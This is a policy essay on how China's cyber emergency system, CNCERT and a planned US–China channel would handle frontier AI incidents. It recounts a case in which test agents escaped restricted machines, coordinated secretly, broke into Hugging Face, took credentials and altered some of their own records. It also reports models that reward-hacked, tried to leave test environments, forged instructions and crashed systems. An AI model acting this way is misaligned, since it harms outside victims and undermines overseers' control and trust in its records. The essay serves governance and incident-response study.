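In *China's Cyber Revenge* (2024), Dakota Cary of the American security company SentinelOne found that the Chinese reports lacked the technical detail needed to check them and that, until 2023, they largely recycled leaked American documents. He says Chinese agencies then often made the accusation through state media with hardly any technical evidence. SentinelOne competes with Chinese companies, but any reader of the reports can confirm that they lack files and network records.

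CNCERT's own reports are better than the ones Cary criticised. The January 2025 reports gave the sequence and timing of each attack and some of the relay addresses the intruders had used. The report on the time centre described 42 tools and how they encrypted their traffic, and said that one resembled a leaked NSA program. Defenders could use the addresses, but these show the route of an attack, not who ordered it, and a description of a program is much less useful than a copy. The accusation against the NSA may well be true, since spying on foreign networks is part of its job. But the published evidence is not enough for an outsider to be sure, and the NSA neither confirms nor denies such claims.

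American and allied reports vary too in how much evidence they publish. In 2013 the American company Mandiant accused a Chinese military unit of hacking and published more than 3,000 domain names, file fingerprints and other traces. In August 2025 agencies from thirteen countries described a campaign against telecoms networks, named three Chinese companies and supplied IP addresses and detection rules. In July 2021 the United States blamed hackers linked to the MSS for attacks on Microsoft's email servers, but the White House statement itself rested on "a high degree of confidence". Governments on both sides ask readers to accept some conclusions that depend on secret intelligence.

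The larger difference is who can contradict the government. Several private companies in different countries had studied the email server attacks before the White House named a culprit, and they had their own data and customers. The Chinese companies best placed to check CNCERT's findings, such as Qihoo 360 and Antiy, work closely with the authorities and seem very unlikely to publish a rebuttal.

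### Does accusing others cost CNCERT its neutrality?

Critics can argue that a CERT depends on people sending it evidence of their own failures. A foreign team that sends CNCERT the logs of an attack now has to consider whether those logs might appear in a report blaming its government or an ally. CNCERT already answers to CAC and may have links to internet filtering, and its accusations make it look even more like an arm of the state.

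CNCERT's defenders can reply that other governments' cyber agencies do the same. CISA, the American agency that absorbed the old US national CERT, regularly joins the NSA and the FBI in publicly accusing China. Australia's cyber security centre, which belongs to APCERT alongside CNCERT, led an advisory in July 2024 against a hacking group that it tied to the MSS. A group of United Nations experts, including Chinese and American members, agreed in 2015 that states should not use emergency response teams for malicious activity abroad, but publishing an accusation does not breach that rule.

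That reply is partly right, but Japan offers a better model. Its government cybersecurity centre and its police signed the July 2024 advisory, but JPCERT/CC, the independent team that exchanges incident reports with CNCERT, did not. China had a similar division until December 2024. The virus centre, the police and the MSS could accuse foreigners of hacking, while CNCERT handled correspondence with foreign teams. Ending that useful arrangement gained China little, since the MSS could have published the same findings.

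The damage is probably small for everyday requests, because the results are easy to check, but it would be larger in an AI emergency. If CNCERT told an American counterpart that a runaway agent on Chinese servers was an accident and that its developer had stopped it, the Americans would have to take CNCERT's word for both. CNCERT would have the same difficulty with a message from CISA. A paper from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) warns that countries that already distrust each other could easily mistake AI-enabled cyber incidents for deliberate escalation. CNCERT and CISA regularly accuse each other's governments of hacking, so they are not well placed to prevent that mistake.

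### The US–China channel for AI incidents

The two governments have started to build a separate channel for this purpose. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), the idea of an emergency line for AI dates to a 2023 meeting in Woodside, California. Follow-up talks in Geneva in May 2024 went badly. Four attendees told the newspaper that the Chinese side dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said Chinese officials naturally see an American proposal to limit a capability as a trap.

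The talks may also have involved the wrong people. The United States sent technical experts, while China sent political and foreign policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. The only agreement of that period came in Peru in November 2024, when both sides committed to keeping AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

Talks resumed after Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed the US and Chinese governments in the spring of 2026. Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May to start an official dialogue. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) that two years had by then passed without one. The first session took place during trade talks in New York and Washington between 20 and 23 September, and at the end of that week the two governments agreed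 to set up an incident channel.

No signed document describes the channel. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, noted that the Washington summit closed without a formal AI agreement. What exists is a pair of official summaries, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes side by side:

- The White House announced a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", using Trump's preferred term, super intelligence, and promised the next exchange "by November 2026".
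- The Chinese State Council announced the same channel "for AI incidents" and placed the next exchange "in November 2026".

Both texts omit details that matter more than the names. The Greek outlet InfoCom (2026) observed that the White House did not say when the channel would open, which incidents would justify using it, or what each side would share. Arab48 (2026), an Arabic news site, added that the White House text does not name the agencies that would operate it. US Treasury Secretary Bessent had said before the summit that the two sides discussed uncontrolled AI agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups, which gives some idea of the channel's intended scope.

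### Who runs the Chinese end

No public document names a Chinese operator. The Ministry of Commerce has said only that Vice Premier He Lifeng and Bessent lead the AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. The ministry's announcement mentions neither CAC nor CNCERT.

Their absence may not mean much, since they did not lead the 2024 dialogue either. CAC and MIIT took part in it as supporting agencies, along with the science ministry and the economic planning agency, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Most likely, He's trade officials will handle the politics and ask CAC for the facts, though this is a guess. That arrangement would add a step between the analysts who understand an incident and the person telling the Americans about it.

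Putting the channel under the trade talks helps because He and Bessent already meet often and have authority from their presidents, but it also ties the channel to the subject on which the two countries quarrel most. Washington tightened its restrictions on Chinese access to AI chips and servers in the same week as the November summit, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. If the trade talks broke down, officials might have to keep the incident channel open without the mechanism that created it.

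The channel also needs competent people to run it. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that leaders' endorsement produces "a channel rather than a process" unless agencies can evaluate models, set thresholds and authorise action. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to oblige its own AI companies to disclose serious incidents. After that, the two sides would need technical staff and a common threshold for alerting each other.

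The experts VOA interviewed disagree on where the threshold should be. Triolo thought a likely trigger would be an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI attack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's trigger would produce many more calls, including some about trivial break-ins, but the calls would come earlier, and regular use would give staff on both sides some practice before a crisis.

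A commentary by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to Chinese state television, proposes more than either of them. The version republished by Wallstreetcn, *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, calls for the two countries to agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control, and then on which incidents they must report to each other, how soon, with what information, and what happens if one of them fails to report. This closely resembles China's domestic reporting rules. Enforcement is the least realistic part, since neither government would accept a penalty from the other. Even so, the commentary suggests that people close to the Chinese negotiators now treat runaway models as a practical problem, which their predecessors in Geneva did not.

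### The channel in November 2026

By November the governments were still describing the channel as something they had agreed to build. In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the two sides had agreed to set up a direct line for alerting each other to serious incidents, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026), from the Hong Kong broadcaster Phoenix Television's ifeng, described the line as an American hope for the coming meeting in Shenzhen.

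Trump and Xi met there on 19 November and promised more cooperation on AI, but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans must always be involved in major military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks. Neither account reports that the incident channel had opened.

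The next formal session, again under He and Bessent, was due on 27 November, according to the Taiwanese United Daily News (*中美人工智慧對話 登場*). No public report seems to have confirmed yet that it took place. In Caixin on 24 November, Gilad Abiri (2026) proposed that once the talks had dealt with incidents, they should take up what developers must do before they release a system.

American specialists have low expectations. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the September results may be close to the most the relationship allows. The Brookings Institution has held unofficial talks with Tsinghua University on AI and national security for seven years. Edelman, a participant, said in Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) that the talks rest on mutual interest, not mutual trust. Mutual interest would be enough for an incident channel if each government sent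 information the other could check, such as server addresses, logs and the time an agent stopped. CERTs have exchanged similar information for decades, so it would make sense to involve their staff in the new channel.

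## A frontier AI emergency taken through the system step by step

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is probably the best-documented AI incident so far, because the developer, the victim and outside researchers have all published accounts of it. It is also a real case of one of the three AI emergencies set out at the start, an agent breaking into another organisation's systems. Suppose that both companies had been Chinese, regulators had designated neither as critical infrastructure, and everything else had happened on the same dates.

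### What happened in July

OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to test how well its models could hack. The models worked as agents on machines that should not have had open internet access. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, they got online on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. They ran code inside its production systems, collected credentials and downloaded four private code repositories.

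Hugging Face noticed the intrusion itself. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company wrote that an autonomous system of AI agents had run the entire attack, but that it did not know which model was behind it. The company had by then contained the intrusion and reported it to law enforcement. OpenAI got an alert about strange activity in its own network on 19 July, linked it to Hugging Face on 20 July, and told the public the next day.

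The scale only became clear in late August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been working separately, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The motive also took weeks to establish. OpenAI (2026) first wrote that the agents were after the test's solutions, but METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked. In the first week, an emergency official would not have known how many agents were involved or why they attacked.

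### When the reporting clocks start

Under the 2025 reporting measures, an ordinary company must report an incident that is at least relatively major within four hours of learning of it. It is fairly clear when the four hours start for the victim. Hugging Face wrote on a Thursday that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week". If it detected the intrusion at noon on Monday, a Chinese victim would have had until 16:00 to tell the provincial cyberspace office, and CAC would have known by 17:00.

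The developer's starting point is much harder to determine, because OpenAI had signs of trouble for almost two months. The table uses the UTC dates from OpenAI's report.

| Date | What somebody knew | Would a reporting clock start? |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | A team at the developer sees agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission | Probably not, because there is no damage to grade |
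| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert; staff trace it to a test and let the test continue | Probably not |
| 5 July | Staff find that somebody has taken administrator control of an internal software store, which has also crashed | Only if the company grades this as relatively major, which is unlikely |
| 6 July | The developer tells the maker of that software about the flaw | Yes, for the maker, if it is Chinese: two days to tell MIIT |
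| 13 July (assumed) | The victim detects the intrusion | Yes, for the victim, if the harm is relatively major |
| 19 July | Another alert at the developer, at 20:03 Beijing time | Possibly: four hours, until 00:03 |
| 20 July | The developer connects its agents with the victim | Disputed, because the developer could call it the victim's incident |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described the early entries as signs that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp in early July how much the agents were communicating. Tests resumed on 7 July, and the agents were online again the next day.

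The reporting deadline that most reliably applies before the attack is the one for the maker of the flawed software. Its report on the flaw would have been due to MIIT on 8 July, three days before the intrusion, but the maker would not have had to mention that an AI agent had found and used the flaw.

A strict developer would have reported the alert of 19 July by midnight. CAC would then have heard by about 01:00, slightly before OpenAI's staff began stopping the test runs at 01:37 Beijing time. The report could not have said who the victim was, because nobody had yet connected the victim to the alert.

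### Who would hold which fact

Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 actions, a list of stolen credentials and, somewhere in its evidence, a host name belonging to OpenAI. OpenAI had the agents' transcripts, knew the purpose of the test and was the only party that could stop the models. On 17 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as an ordinary customer, whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had saved, and Hugging Face recognised two of them as ones it had already replaced.

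CERTs routinely match evidence from different organisations. If the victim had reported on 13 July, CNCERT could have looked up the host name as soon as it appeared in the evidence and telephoned the developer. The call would have come too late to help the victim, because the attack was nearly over, but it might have stopped the agents before 19 July, when they took control of more of the developer's own network.

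CNCERT would also need an AI model it could use to analyse attack logs. Hugging Face first tried to analyse its logs with commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on its own machines and finished in hours what would usually take days. It advised others to have such a model vetted and ready in advance. That should be easier for CNCERT than for most foreign teams, since many of the strongest open models are Chinese.

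### Grade, command and containment

On Monday afternoon, officials could only have guessed the incident's grade. No critical system had stopped. The victim was still checking whether customer data had leaked, and the threshold for a leak is a million people. Nobody could yet have known whether the cost of rebuilding systems and hiring specialists would pass 5 million yuan. The 2017 plan's data test fits better, because stolen source code could count as important sensitive information. Officials could reasonably have graded the incident as general or relatively major. The involvement of 700 agents would not have affected the grade, because none of the criteria cover the attackers' number or capability.

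At either grade, local authorities run the response under their own plans. If the developer was in Beijing and the victim in Hangzhou, each local government would have run its own response. The emergency office could have issued a warning covering both places, but no commander would have had authority over both.

The victim could contain the incident on its own systems by closing the flaws and replacing credentials, but stopping the source took longer. OpenAI began ending the test runs within six hours of the alert of 19 July, had reportedly shut down all work with the model family by 23 July, and stopped training and running the main model on 25 July. On 29 July it shut down one more version that it had overlooked. If officials had been assured on 23 July that everything had stopped, that assurance would have been wrong until 29 July.

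In an update of 28 July, OpenAI wrote that the models had also used leaked credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the incident. OpenAI told the owners itself, which the 2025 reporting measures would not have required a Chinese developer to do.

### The review

For an incident below the major level, the local authority or ministry should finish its investigation within 30 days of the end of the response. If the response had ended on 29 July, the report would have been due on 28 August, two days after OpenAI and METR published theirs. But the Chinese report would have gone to officials, with no duty to publish it.

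METR's study shows what such a review involves. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and worked through about 1,300 transcripts. There was so much material that they had to delegate most of the reading to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. OpenAI chose the period they could examine and could remove non-public information from their text. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. It wrote that, except where noted, the redactions had not hidden anything important.

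The outsiders' scope excluded OpenAI's handling of the earlier alerts, so they could explain the attack but not why testing had continued. A Chinese investigation would have to address that question, because the 2017 plan requires it to establish who was responsible.

The evidence was also less reliable than in an ordinary intrusion. METR found that agents had altered parts of their own records in about 7% of the transcripts it assessed, always on a small scale. CNCERT's analysts are used to intruders who delete logs, but here the agents under investigation also produced the main record of their actions. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, recreate the situation, read complete transcripts and interview staff. None of the Chinese rules on cyber incidents mentions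 running a suspect model.

### A released model that helps with a weapon

Of the other two emergencies, the one involving a weapon would trigger almost nothing in the system. Suppose a Chinese developer publishes a model for anyone to download, and a year later somebody uses a copy at home to get past a difficult step in growing a dangerous pathogen.

The network carries no malicious traffic and no service stops, so the 2017 plan does not cover the case. The separate plan for information content fits little better, because it deals with prohibited material that spreads online, whereas this case involves one private answer on one computer.

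If the person used an online service instead, the provider could see the conversation and might treat it as a content incident under TC260's voluntary emergency guide. Police might notice a suspicious purchase. Otherwise, the first official alarm would probably come from a hospital through the health reporting system, and it would not mention AI. The National Health Commission would lead the response, and it might take weeks before anyone asked CAC what the model could do.

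Containment is the weakest step. Chinese websites could delete the model's files, which would slow new downloads but leave every existing copy working. China's newest control on AI does not help either, because it exempts technology that is already public through open source. Lianhe Zaobao (联合早报, 2026) reported that on 16 October 2026 the commerce ministry proposed restricting exports of 23 AI technologies, including large models and agents. The ministry warned that non-state groups could misuse them. US Treasury Secretary Bessent said of the Chinese authorities, "I think that they didn't realize how powerful their open source models are", according to The News International's *U.S. proposes AI emergency alert system with China*. He has an interest in that argument, but the exemption shows that he is at least partly right about the limits of control.

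### A developer that loses control of its model

A loss of control inside a company is plausible, since OpenAI came close to one before 8 July. Agents under test had found ways to communicate, reached the internet without permission and taken administrator control of an internal system. Hardly anyone outside the company had been affected, although some agents had used leaked credentials to create files on Hugging Face in May. Staff could still shut the system down, and did, so the loss of control was not complete.

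Alarms went off inside the company on 27 June and 5 July, and a Chinese software maker would have had to report the flaw. But no step would have informed officials that a model was acting outside its limits. Under the incident levels, only the crash of an internal server would count, and it would be graded general at most. CAC could issue a warning before any harm occurred, but only if it knew about the threat.

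The response therefore depends on the developer's own staff interpreting the signs correctly. In June, the staff on call at OpenAI decided that the test could continue. They had a plausible explanation, because a hacking test is supposed to produce suspicious activity. A Chinese engineer in the same position would have the same excuse for continuing, and a much stronger excuse for not calling a regulator.

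The table puts the three emergencies side by side.

| Step | Agents break into another company | Released model helps with a weapon | Developer loses control internally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | The victim, within days; the developer later | A hospital or the police; the provider only if the person uses an online service | The developer's own alerts, if staff understand them |
| Reporting | The victim, if the harm is large enough; the developer's duty is unclear | No duty under the cyber rules; health and police reports after the harm | No clear duty |
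| Grading | General or relatively major | None on the cyber scale | General at most |
| Command | Local authorities, possibly in two provinces | National Health Commission or police | The company |
| Containment | Victim closes flaws; developer stops the model | Existing copies remain | Developer, or the data centre if somebody tells it |
| Review | Local authority, within 30 days, unpublished | Health or criminal inquiry, perhaps without the model | The company, if it wishes |

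### The case for leaving AI incidents to a CERT

The best argument for the cyber system is that the real incidents of 2026 mostly resembled the first column. Besides the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic disclosed in October that its Claude models had done things nobody had asked for on other organisations' systems, including US government websites. Lianhe Zaobao's report on the disclosure lists agents that used basic software flaws to run commands and agents that got around limits on access to public data. A CERT can respond to both by warning the website's owner, tracing the address and publishing advice, without understanding why the model did it.

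CERTs responded quickly to the Hugging Face case. ThaiCERT's *Hugging Face, Major Open-Source AI Platform, Hacked by Automated AI Agent* (2026) appeared on 21 July, the day OpenAI named its models. There is also political interest. Kevin Xu, the hedge fund founder, told AFP that the cybersecurity effects of agents acting without human oversight would rank very high among Beijing's concerns (Gulf News).

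Intrusions are overrepresented in the public record because they leave logs with a victim who has a reason to complain. When an agent misbehaves inside one company, only that company has the logs. Even Anthropic's list includes incidents that a CERT would struggle to handle, such as a model submitting forms it should not have and another sending the police a false tip about a murder. A false tip sent through a public website is ordinary traffic, and the police might spend days on it before anyone thought of AI.

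### What Chinese developers disclose

Chinese developers have described similar behaviour in their own models, although in milder forms. Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, went through their technical papers of 2026 in the newsletter *AI Under Heaven*. The common cause is "reward hacking", which means that a model looks for a way to score well on a task without doing it as intended. He found the following:

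- Xiaomi, Z.ai and DeepSeek reported agents that used the network access in their test environments to look for answers outside.
- DeepSeek's model reached an outside website by another route after being denied access. It also tried to forge official instructions and brought down internal systems.
- Moonshot wrote that its Kimi K3 model sometimes crashed the company's systems during training.
- Alibaba tested several models and found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the most inclined to try to leave its test environment. Its own Qwen3.8 tried too. The study did not measure whether the attempts worked.
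- MiniMax wrote openly about reward hacking in mathematics and in chatbots, but not about attempts to leave a test environment.

None of these papers describes a model breaking out of a properly secured environment or harming another organisation, and Colville knew of no outside tester who had shown it. AsiaOne's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report, seems to contradict him by reporting that Kimi K3 got around a test environment of the UK's AI Security Institute in August. Colville describes an August test of the same model by an American start-up, Frontier Security, in a misconfigured environment that let it reach selected websites. The two accounts may concern the same test, since the British institute publishes testing software that others can use. If so, the model did not break out of a properly secured environment.

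These papers are useful but cannot replace incident reports. A crashed training system would probably count as a general incident, so CAC might learn of it only when the paper came out. Companies also choose what to include in them. Z.ai used to have a public web page listing software flaws its model had found, but it removed the list and wrote that it would publish future findings through state databases. According to Colville, many Chinese laboratories also have no whistleblower policy.

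The government may soon ask for more. Wang Ruomeng, an official at China's economic planning agency, said at a briefing this autumn that developers and operators should disclose safety risks, accidents and vulnerabilities, according to the South Korean broadcaster SBS (2026). She also said work on AI legislation was speeding up, but SBS gives no deadline and does not say who would receive the disclosures.

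### Where CAICT sees the difference from cybersecurity

CAICT's January report on AI safety governance (中国信息通信研究院, 2026) gives three reasons why cyber methods do not carry over easily to AI, all of which matter in an emergency. Fixing known flaws one at a time is not enough, because new kinds of failure keep appearing. Testers find it hard to measure and reproduce failures, which often depend on the situation. Nobody knows the limits of what a model can do, so defenders have to prepare for unknown risks as well as known flaws.

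The second point is the most awkward for a CERT. CNCERT can run a malicious program on an isolated machine and see the same result each time, but a model that behaved badly in its original setting may behave well in the laboratory. CAICT notes that tracing an output to its cause is very hard in a model with hundreds of billions of parameters. CyberScoop's *Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026) reports that OpenAI reached a related conclusion, calling the breach a failure of alignment (getting a model to act as its developers intend) as much as a failure of security.

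CAICT also complained that the industry had no agreed procedure for finding, reporting, assessing and repairing AI risks, and no shared platform for information about them. Some risks kept spreading because companies assessed them late or repaired them incompletely. The report appeared two months after the reporting measures took effect, and CAICT evidently did not think the measures solved these problems.

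Hu Naying (呼娜英, 2026), a deputy head of safety governance at CAICT's AI institute, gave more detail in October. CAICT had tried to reproduce the foreign incidents, and under certain test conditions some frontier models, which Hu does not name, exceeded their authority and attacked real systems. Hu cautions that some tests switch off the safeguards of public products, and that apparently deceptive behaviour does not show that a model has humanlike intentions. Hu also warns that an agent's abnormal actions can go unnoticed among many normal ones, and that telling it not to go online is no substitute for cutting its connection.

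Hu wants officials to grade risks by a model's abilities and potential harm, improve incident reporting, and clarify who is responsible for the safety of high-risk training and tests. These requests match three of the weakest steps in the table above.

### Whether other countries should copy China

In Open Forum's *Australia needs an AI crisis plan*, Emily Grundy and Greg Sadler of the charity Good Ancestors call China the only country with a national plan for an AI crisis and argue that Australia should follow its example. They reason that Australia's cyber plan covers only events that harm the confidentiality, integrity or availability of systems and data. A model could help with a biological weapon or copy itself without causing any such harm, so a cyber response would bring in the wrong people with the wrong instructions.

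The paper is right about the gap in Australia, but copying China's approach would not close it. The paper says that China's 2025 overall plan lists AI alongside earthquakes and cyberattacks as a potential disaster, but the plan only asks the authorities to monitor AI and gives no agency the lead. The severity levels and four phases that the paper mentions seem to come from TC260's guide.

The paper's own proposals are better than the model it recommends, and China could use them too. It proposes that governments meet AI developers and data centre operators before a crisis and agree who may order which measure. The measures could include restricting access to a model, returning to an earlier version, isolating systems or asking the companies that supply computing power to step in. The paper also proposes bringing the largest AI computing providers under the law on critical infrastructure.

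### The smallest changes that would close the gaps

Most of the gaps need only a few sentences in documents that CAC or TC260 already controls.

| Gap | Smallest change | Who could make it |
|---|---|---|
| A developer can treat an attack by its agent as the victim's incident | State in the official explanation of the reporting measures that it is also the developer's incident | CAC |
| Levels depend on damage | Add an example to the annex: an AI agent that enters somebody else's system, or takes control of the system meant to contain it, is at least relatively major | CAC |
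| The 12387 form has no place for AI | Add a box for AI systems, the model's name and the person who can stop it | CAC and CNCERT |
| Nobody clearly leads | Give the emergency office the lead until the cause is known, with the National Health Commission beside it in biological cases | CAC, in a revised 2017 plan |
| CNCERT cannot examine a model | Certify a model-testing laboratory as a support team, and require developers to give it logs and test access | CAC; the duty may need a legal rule |
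| An agent can alter its own records | Require logs that the agent cannot reach | TC260, in the mandatory standard for agents |
| Nobody outside checks that the model has stopped | Require a check before a response ends | CAC, in the plan |
| Employees have no protection | Forbid retaliation against people who use the hotline | CAC or legislators |
| Nobody can recall a published model | Test for dangerous abilities before publication | CAC, by extending its assessments to published models |

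The new example in the annex would help most, because a higher grade also brings the duty to report. It would have to be narrow. If every attempt to reach an outside website were reportable, CNCERT would receive more reports than it could handle, and companies would start writing them carelessly. Chinese companies describe such attempts as a routine nuisance of training, and OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July tests alone. With the narrower wording, a developer in OpenAI's position would have had to report by 5 July at the latest, six days before the intrusion.

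OpenAI is now writing a similar scale for its own staff. The company admits in its report that agents' behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. The triggers will include attempts to get around restrictions and unauthorised coordination between agents, even if no one has been harmed. OpenAI will also decide in advance who may pause a system. Chinese regulators could ask developers for the same two documents.

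Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has called for tamper-proof records and an "emergency brake" for authorised staff, which would cover two further rows of the table. His proposal, made in a social media post, is for companies that use AI and is not binding. The US government's new AI task force went further on 9 October and told companies to immediately disclose incidents involving models, but it did not specify the consequences it threatened. China has fixed deadlines and fines but has not clearly stated that they apply to a model's behaviour.

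Outside checks could meet more resistance because developers would worry about their trade secrets. China has not proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies, an idea Anthropic has suggested, although Chinese standards allow developers to commission outside assessments, according to AsiaOne. The minister of state security, Chen Yixin, has asked for a supervision platform for AI safety and regular guidance on risks, according to the Hong Kong site etnet (經濟通, 2026). But none of the six risks his article lists is a Chinese developer losing control of its own model, so a platform built around them could miss the case in which officials most need help.

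Only the last row of the table is more than a small change. A test before publication would delay releases, and Chinese companies have built much of their reputation abroad on open models. But the test is the only step in that emergency that CAC could take before the harm occurs, using its existing staff and procedures. After publication, the most useful thing CAC could do is tell the National Health Commission what the model can explain, so that doctors know what to look for.
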